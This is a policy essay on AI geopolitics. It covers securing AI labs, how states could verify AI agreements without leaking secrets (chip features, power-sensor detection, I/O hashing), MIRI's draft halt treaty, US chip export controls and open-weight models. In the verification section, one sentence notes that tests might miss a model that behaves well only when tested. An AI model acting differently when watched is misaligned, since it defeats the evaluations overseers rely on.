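Protecting a project from everyone except the most capable states also gets harder as AI improves at hacking. Next year, a criminal group may be able to exploit a weakness that only a major intelligence service can exploit today, so a laboratory that stopped improving its security at SL4 would soon fall below that level.

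RAND researchers have proposed strategies that rely more on protection than on exposure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances to the rival. A country that can recover from sabotage is a less tempting target and has less reason to panic when something breaks. Mueller also observes that most protective measures do little to help a country attack, and that being able to trace attacks is useful under any strategy.

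Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, would take it as confirmation of hostile intentions if a state heavily protected its project and refused to negotiate. Whether they or the RAND researchers are right depends largely on what superintelligence can do. Protection keeps the peace by making an attack pointless if superintelligence gives its owner only an ordinary advantage. But if it lets the owner dominate everyone else, protection removes the only check that other countries have, and they may attack while they still can.

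American laboratories can improve their security before settling this argument, because most of the improvements they still need would mainly keep out criminals, terrorists and ordinary spies. They would have to settle it before moving to SL5, which takes years to build and which a rival could detect before it was finished. Inspections could then reassure the rival that a well-protected project was not seeking dominance. They would be less reassuring if inspectors found that the project was seeking dominance and the rival could not stop it.

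## Can a country prove it keeps an AI agreement without exposing its secrets?

Inspectors could reassure a country that its rival's AI project was not a bid for dominance, but they would also see things the rival wants to hide. So a government that turns inspectors away may be cheating or only protecting its secrets, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms control agreements. Rivals usually arm at great expense when they could agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. A state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, which would remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the common explanation for why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help their own side in a war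 or an arms race.

### The two thresholds

An agreement with inspections has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency: inspectors must be likely enough to catch a violation that cheating is not worthwhile. The second is security: inspectors must learn so little else that their government gains more by keeping the agreement than by exploiting what they saw. A deal is possible only if the minimum inspection needed for transparency does not exceed the maximum that security allows.

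A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deal can fail. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. Suppose a state that cheats gains 60 points if nobody notices and loses 20 if somebody does. Cheating has no expected benefit when 20p is at least 60(1 − p), which means p must be at least 75 percent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 50 points to the inspecting state, while attacking would be worth 20 + 50p, because inspections that catch more cheating also reveal more targets. Attacking becomes the better choice once p exceeds 60 percent. Any inspections good enough to deter cheating would therefore also make attacking the better choice, so the two states go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

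Changing either requirement can make the agreement workable. If a cheater who was caught lost 60 points instead of 20, the minimum level would fall to 50 percent, and any level between 50 and 60 percent would work. If better-designed inspections revealed fewer targets, so that attacking was worth only 20 + 20p points, its value would never exceed 40 points and any level from 75 percent up would be safe.

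In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the states bargain over many periods and an attempt to arm may take several of them to succeed. Their transparency requirement, when inspections are in place, is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one that was caught and punished. S is the total value the two sides save by keeping the deal, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. A weapon that a state can build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance of power, therefore needs closer monitoring.

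In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Exposing fewer secrets during inspections can therefore help as much as getting better at detecting cheating.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that monitoring has to be more intrusive when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that it exposes more when the technology is spread through a country's economy and armed forces. AI is a hard case on both counts, and a single AI data centre may hold the secrets of a company, its customers and an army.

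### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. He had reason to fear that inspections would help people trying to kill or overthrow him, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

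Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to reveal serious cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, meaning one that each side can check without the other's help. Aircraft were different because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Intrusive inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them at home. Its stocks of war material were so low that inspectors would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth.

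During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they sat on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on these missiles provided for narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

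The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases matter, though secrecy may not have caused all of that spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that governments must want a deal before it matters how to enforce one. Bad relations can also end inspections that work. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

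### How to confirm a warhead without seeing it

New START let inspectors count the warheads on a missile of their choice, but the host could cover the warheads first. The treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors did not need to see how they worked. This shows how limiting what inspectors check can protect a secret.

Some treaties require a measurement close to the weapon. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the explosion's power from how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The rules that followed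 let the host block signals that might reveal the bomb's design, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The experiment let both sides learn what the method detected and what secrets it could expose before they had to rely on it.

An agreement to dismantle warheads would raise a harder problem, because inspectors would want to know whether an object was a real warhead rather than a dummy. They can find out by measuring its radiation, but the measurement also reveals what the warhead is made of and how its parts fit together. Engineers have therefore built information barriers, sealed devices that take the measurement and show only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the device records nothing else, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the light.

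Researchers at Princeton University found a way to reduce the need for trust. The inspector fires neutrons through a warhead already accepted as genuine and through the object under test, and detectors behind each object count the neutrons that get through. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads every detector with a count that cancels out the genuine warhead's pattern. Where 300 neutrons should pass, the owner loads 700, and where 400 should pass, 600. A genuine warhead then gives 1,000 everywhere, which reveals nothing about its design. A dummy that let through 450 neutrons at the first spot would give 1,150 there. The inspector decides which set of detectors goes behind which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set for a dummy.

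Tests have used ordinary metal objects instead of warheads. The method proves only that two objects match, so inspectors still need a genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile.

### What an inspector would see in a data centre

Suppose the United States and China banned training runs above a certain size, and Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre to check. They could learn much more than they needed:

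| Information | Why the host might hide it | Does a limit on training need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Reveals the country's AI capacity | Yes |
| Power use over time | Reveals when large projects start and stop | Partly, to check declared work |
| Computing used by each job | Reveals the scale of the next model | Only whether it exceeds the limit |
| Building layout, guards and network | Helps a thief or saboteur | No |
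| Training code and methods | Could cut a rival's costs | Only inside a sealed checking facility |
| Model weights | Would hand over the model | Only inside a sealed checking facility |
| Customers' data | May include military or private work | No |
| Results of safety tests | Could reveal dangerous abilities | No, but a rule on testing before release would |

Revealing how many chips a data center holds gives away little, because a rival can already estimate the number from purchases, power supplies and satellite images. The building's layout is a bigger problem, because inspectors can't avoid seeing some of it even though they don't need it to check compliance. Escorts, fixed routes and covers over equipment would help limit what they see.

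*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. An inspector who counts 10,000 chips in May cannot tell from that visit what the chips did in June. Continuous checks need compute accounting, as described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The operator records all work done on the chips, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip time was too short for a banned training run.

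Inspectors would have little margin for error. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and does useful work 40 percent of the time. Together they could perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit that one draft treaty proposes, in about three days. To rule out a run of that size over a month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of the chips' capacity, or more than 99 percent if there were 100,000 chips.

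### Six ways to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer produced its models as it declared, that the models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden other data centres. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

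| Layer | What it could prove | What it could leak | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Code or weights, if the features are flawed | Tampering with the chip or its keys | Basic versions exist, but a major state might break them |
| Network taps | That traffic between chips fits the declared work | The content of that traffic | Falsifying traffic or using another route | Needs development |
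| Sensors, such as power meters | That chips did about as much work as declared | The timing and scale of projects | Disguising one kind of work as another | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Unrelated secrets | Using a small, loyal team | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
| Staff interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Unrelated secrets | Coaching staff to lie | Could start soon, effect uncertain |
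| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Whatever else spies find | Concealment and deception | In use, effect uncertain |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Several weaker layers could also be effective together. If each of the six had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all of them less than 2 percent of the time. But the layers can fail together. A secret data centre with smuggled chips would escape every device installed at declared sites, so only people and spies could find it.

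Methods that rely on people are the easiest to start, but AI may weaken them. If 500 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 39 percent. Staff in a country that punishes leakers severely may be much less likely to talk than staff elsewhere, so whistleblower programmes could also expose one side more than the other.

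In one mechanism Scher and Thiergart examine, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, since the signal has to travel there and back. This reveals only the chip's general location. But a cheater who extracted the chip's secret digital key could answer from another machine, so the method needs better protection against tampering than current chips provide.

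Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Spreading a training run across several groups usually requires them to exchange large updates repeatedly. At a megabyte per second, each uncompressed exchange could take as long as copying out the model's weights, which was more than 11 days in the earlier example. That speed would still allow well over 100,000 words of plain text per second, enough to answer many customers. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But it proves little about what the chips are doing, and cheaters might find ways to train with much less communication. The limits would also protect weights from theft, so a country could have its own reasons to install them.

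Under an agreement on testing, both sides could approve the tests and run them on chips with secure zones, which would keep each side's data hidden from the other. Inspectors would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined state. Even a secure test would not catch a model that behaved well only when tested.

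Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor would monitor the chip's work and could enforce agreed rules. Its design would be public, so each side could check it for hidden functions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that such a device could make a chip's future behaviour verifiable as well as its past behaviour, for example by blocking the chip from joining a training run above the limit.

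These devices could prove a lot without revealing much, but a flaw in the seal or the processor could expose the chip's work or let a cheater falsify the results. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. A government might still fear that a device able to enforce rules could let a rival switch off its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

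### Tests and designs from 2026

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor outside a chip could reveal hidden training. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded about 23 hours of current. Kimpson then fitted a detection program to recordings of permitted work, including idle time and answering questions with a model, but gave it no examples of training. The program flagged anything that didn't match the permitted work.

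The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Detectors that learn from examples of training have been less reliable when training is hidden in ways those examples don't include. Kimpson reports that one earlier detector caught only 43 percent of training hidden in such a way.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and the inspectors know something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test whether the monitor detects known training, but this does not expose every corrupted recording.

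Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and no operator adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings or accept slower detection. The method would also be little help in checking the waiting period that Amodei wants before a new model helps to build the next one, because a model doing AI research may draw power in much the same way as one answering customers.

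To check that kind of rule, inspectors need evidence of what a model produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each message it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message but doesn't reveal its content. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator sends the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the result matches.

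If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. So 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in 1,000, but only a 27 percent chance if the operator falsified one in 10,000.

The design also addresses the distrust that troubles warhead inspectors. Passive splitters send the operator a copy of the light in the cable, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. The device also changes the timing and labels of messages, because an operator might otherwise hide data in them.

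The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out by cable, but it would not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out or find an undeclared data centre. Cankaya and colleagues had not built it when they published the design, but they thought a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is far less than frontier AI costs, so governments could pay for several competing prototypes before deciding whether to negotiate.

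Researchers from the US and China are already discussing which verification mechanisms to build. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, but cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further testing. Joint research of this kind would let both sides look for flaws before either relied on the results.

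### Paying a rival to stop

A state that benefits more from an agreement has less reason to cheat, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose that the leading country provide this benefit by sharing some of its discoveries if the lagging country agrees not to pursue a more dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and inspects those that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

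Whether both sides prefer a deal to a race depends on the size of the lead. Suppose, in an example much simpler than Stafford and Trager's model, that winning a race is worth 100 points, racing loses each side 10, and the laggard has a chance q of winning. In a deal, the leader wins for certain but shares technology, which loses the leader 20 points and gains the laggard 25. The laggard prefers the deal if q is below 35 percent, and the leader prefers it if q is above 10 percent. A leader that is very far ahead would therefore rather race than share its technology, and a laggard that is close behind would rather race than accept the offer. Stafford and Trager similarly find that when the rewards of winning are high, a deal requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small.

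A leader could offer money instead, but it might not keep paying. If the laggard stopped all its research, it would fall too far behind to threaten to race, and the leader could stop paying. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also find that these bargains can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

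The approach has two weaknesses for AI. First, a general-purpose model that helps scientists design medicines may also help an army, much as civilian nuclear assistance helped India build the device it tested in 1974. Second, China would have to accept second place in the technology that both governments consider most important. Because the gap is about seven months, Chinese leaders may think they have too good a chance of winning to make that bargain. A narrower exchange, such as access to American medical AI in return for limits on automated AI research, is easier to imagine, but it would still need a way to detect breaches.

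### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a much more demanding treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They think the halt would have to extend beyond the two countries because developers elsewhere could catch up within a couple of years.

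The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times that many operations to train, but people could keep using existing models. No one could have more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

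Under the same assumptions as before, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The chip limit would therefore prevent small groups from secretly reaching the banned scale quickly, but not from exceeding the lower threshold without approval. Because better training methods would make each permitted operation more useful, the draft would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

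A participating state would have to reveal the location of nearly all its AI chips, its production of new ones and the purpose of its larger training runs. At first, inspectors would also have ongoing physical access to monitored chips. Exempting the armed forces and intelligence agencies would leave an obvious loophole, so the rules would have to cover them too, although the trade-off between verification and secrecy is most severe there. Checking the research limits would mean interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers, who might disclose unrelated secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studying how to check such limits could also teach people how to evade them.

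Scher and colleagues concede that verifying their proposed halt could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. They accept both because they think a race could cause human extinction. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a halt would need especially close monitoring, because one secret project could matter enormously when everyone else had stopped. But a halt would also make some secrets less valuable, such as methods for training larger models, which a rival could not legally use while the agreement lasted. The secrets of military sites would remain just as valuable, so the agreement seems most likely to fail over those sites, even if both governments wanted it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages.

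### Promises without inspectors

The international calls of November 2026 ask for much less. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines, and without common limits on risk, inspectors would have had nothing definite to check.

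Later that month, Trump and Xi's statement on human involvement in military decisions raised a similar problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other in minutes.

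Promises without inspections can still be useful when neither side gains much by breaking them, as with promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control. But a country that secretly broke a promise to slow down AI development might gain a decisive lead. If a state had to be 81 percent sure that its rival was holding back, as in the riskier version of the invented game, a public declaration would hardly be enough.

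On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). An independent body could in principle avoid the trade-off, because its staff could see everything they needed and tell other governments only whether a country was keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq even though they worked for the United Nations.

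## Should a country withhold chips and models from others?

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. This lets inspectors check compliance with an AI agreement partly by counting chips, and it also lets the United States withhold chips from China. But anyone can copy model weights almost for free, so a government can withhold a model only until somebody publishes the weights.

### How the American chip controls work

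The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), the United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019, added AI chips in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

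The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compares chips by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licenses to export such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is under a set limit. Sellers must show that their exports will not delay American orders and that they ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as to American customers. AsiaOne reports that in November the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could legally buy.

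But a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them over the internet. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres owned by others.

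The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap on 19 November. Chips now need a licence if they are going to an overseas data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because the bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. Sales to American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

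Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold for large-scale computing as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 38 days, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore allows enough computing for ordinary business and small models but not for frontier training. However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

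### What the controls have done to China's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power but 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Cottier estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

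Export controls explain only part of this. Chinese laboratories also have less money, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, thinks smuggled chips could account for the difference. Nanos and colleagues, relying partly on private data, give a much higher estimate for all routes of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or about a million chips if each chip and its supporting equipment needs 1.5 kilowatts. The public trade figures are not enough to determine the total,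 because they include ordinary servers and countries record the origin of goods differently.

The future of the gap depends on American policy and on how many chips China can make for itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
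|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict limits on sales, smuggling and renting | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the gap between the United States and China if China struggles to make chips, but widen it much less if China succeeds. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other opponents of the controls argue that strict controls would make China succeed. If they are right, the United States is choosing between strict controls with fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and looser controls with slow growth. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so the United States would gain nothing from strict controls and would lose some goodwill.

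The evidence from the H200 counts against the view that looser export controls would keep China dependent on American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. He is defending his government's policy, but if he is right, Beijing wants self-reliance even when Washington is willing to sell, and its dependence would not last long.

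### From chips to better models

A country with more chips does not get a proportionately longer lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one strong model, but it then has fewer for experiments and customers.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a sevenfold advantage in computing should give a lead of roughly 21 months. The actual lead has averaged seven months. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and American companies also divide their chips among competing projects and use many of them to serve customers. Rhodium Group expects strict controls to raise the American computing advantage from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. At Aschenbrenner's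 rate, that increase would add less than eight months to the lead, and perhaps only two or three if chips keep producing as little lead as they have so far.

Recent reports are consistent with a modest effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation adding to the pressure. Published models may also understate what China has. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the security expert Alex Stamos said Chinese laboratories could well have much better private models.

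### What withholding chips does for one country and for everyone

The national security case for controls is that they lengthen the American lead and limit what China's military can do with AI. BIS fears that China could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. Controls work best against dangers that depend on scale. A state needs many chips to run 100,000 hacking agents, but only a few to ask a model about a pathogen. China's military may also get first use of whatever chips the country has, which would leave the shortage mainly to civilians.

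Controls can also make everyone safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster becomes more likely as more teams join the race. If chips are scarce, fewer teams can compete at the frontier, and a later agreement needs fewer signatures. Scarce chips are also easier to count. As 何 notes, Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so its customs records show roughly where they go. The November rule also requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. An agreement could build on those records if Washington were willing to share them.

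Controls might also make it easier for the United States to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers, so it could pause and still expect to stay ahead. Rhodium Group reports a stronger version of this argument from supporters of strict controls, who say the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows too.

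But controls damage trust. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip rules were one of Xi Jinping's main requests at the September summit. The day before the summit, Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many governments therefore see American proposals for AI safety as another way to keep them behind. A rival that is far behind may also take more risks to catch up.

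Controls can also end the scarcity that makes them useful, by pushing China to build a complete supply chain of its own. Taiwanese customs records would then no longer show how many chips China has, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. The United States would lose its best bargaining tool too, because China would not make concessions for chips it no longer needed.

Withholding chips serves both national security and the safety of humanity if it widens the leading country's advantage, that country uses the time for safety work, and it remains willing to relax the controls in return for limits it can verify. The first condition may well hold for the next few years. The second is doubtful under an administration that wants to win the race, and the third depends on what trade each side would accept.

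### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its chip controls and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) says Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a broad bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

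Singer mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, but the rest of the essay suggests his reasons. Disagreement over chip controls helped to derail the 2024 talks in Geneva. Since then, China has invested more in safety for its own reasons. For example, the Shanghai AI Lab now runs tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called its results similar to his company's. Singer wants talks about risks that both countries already have reason to manage. "AI safety in parallel," from his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan, rests on the same idea.

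There are other good reasons to be cautious about giving China chips in exchange for safety measures. China would have an incentive to hold back the next measure until the United States offered more. It could also break its promise after the chips arrived, and the United States could not take them back.

These objections are strongest against rewarding China for measures it wants anyway. They are weaker for a slowdown, which would require China to give something up. In the invented game from earlier, each state expects 58.8 points if both go fast. Suppose one state supplies chips that cut its own chance of winning from 50 percent to 45, and in return both are careful. The supplier then expects 0.96 × (0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 40) = 64.3 points. If the rival takes the chips and goes fast anyway, and the supplier notices in time to speed up too, the supplier expects 56.3. The deal is therefore worthwhile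 if the rival is at least 31 percent likely to keep its word. If the supplier would notice too late, it needs to be much more confident that the rival will keep its word.

Renting chips would be safer than selling them, because an American cloud provider could cut off a customer as soon as it found a breach. BIS reviews licences for overseas data centres case by case, so it could in principle grant licences for Chinese companies that accept outside safety tests. This would be a small, reversible trial of exchanging access to chips for safety testing.

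The United States currently uses its controls to bargain for things other than safety. President Trump suggested that, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A government that relaxes its controls to protect a trade truce has fewer concessions left to offer in negotiations over safety.

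### Why governments want their models to spread

With open-weight models, governments face the opposite temptation, to give away too much. A company that builds its products on a Chinese model is likely to keep using Chinese tools and updates, and may later buy Chinese chips that run the model well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* warns that if Chinese companies captured the world market, the revenue and data would help them overtake American ones. It recommends that the United States spread its own AI technology abroad first.

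China has done well with this strategy. In June 2026, Axios reported that a free Chinese model, GLM-5.2, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agent tasks, and that such models could appeal to foreign companies that want cheaper alternatives to American models. The next month, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, presenting it to poorer countries as a way to share the technology.

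Amazon responded on 1 December with Ergo, an open-weight model that it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese ones. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), from The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

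Ergo probably serves American interests without making anyone much less safe, since an attacker who wanted a coding model could already download a stronger one. But coding scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in biology, so a developer would have to test separately whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

The same reasoning becomes risky when every developer relies on it. If each one compares its model only with the best model already available, open models can become dangerous through a series of small steps that each look harmless. The developer that first releases a model with a new dangerous ability deserves the largest share of the blame and also has the most customers to win.

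### Why nobody can take a model back

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can block the users who exploit it, retrain the model or switch it off. If the company has published the weights, it can do none of these things, because it does not know who has copies and cannot change them. The danger can also grow after release, since users can give the model better tools or more computing power than its developer tested it with.

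Even careful testing leaves a risk when there are many releases. Suppose tests miss a seriously dangerous ability in one model out of 50. If developers publish 20 models, the chance that at least one has such an ability is 33 percent. With closed models, the developers could correct most of these mistakes.

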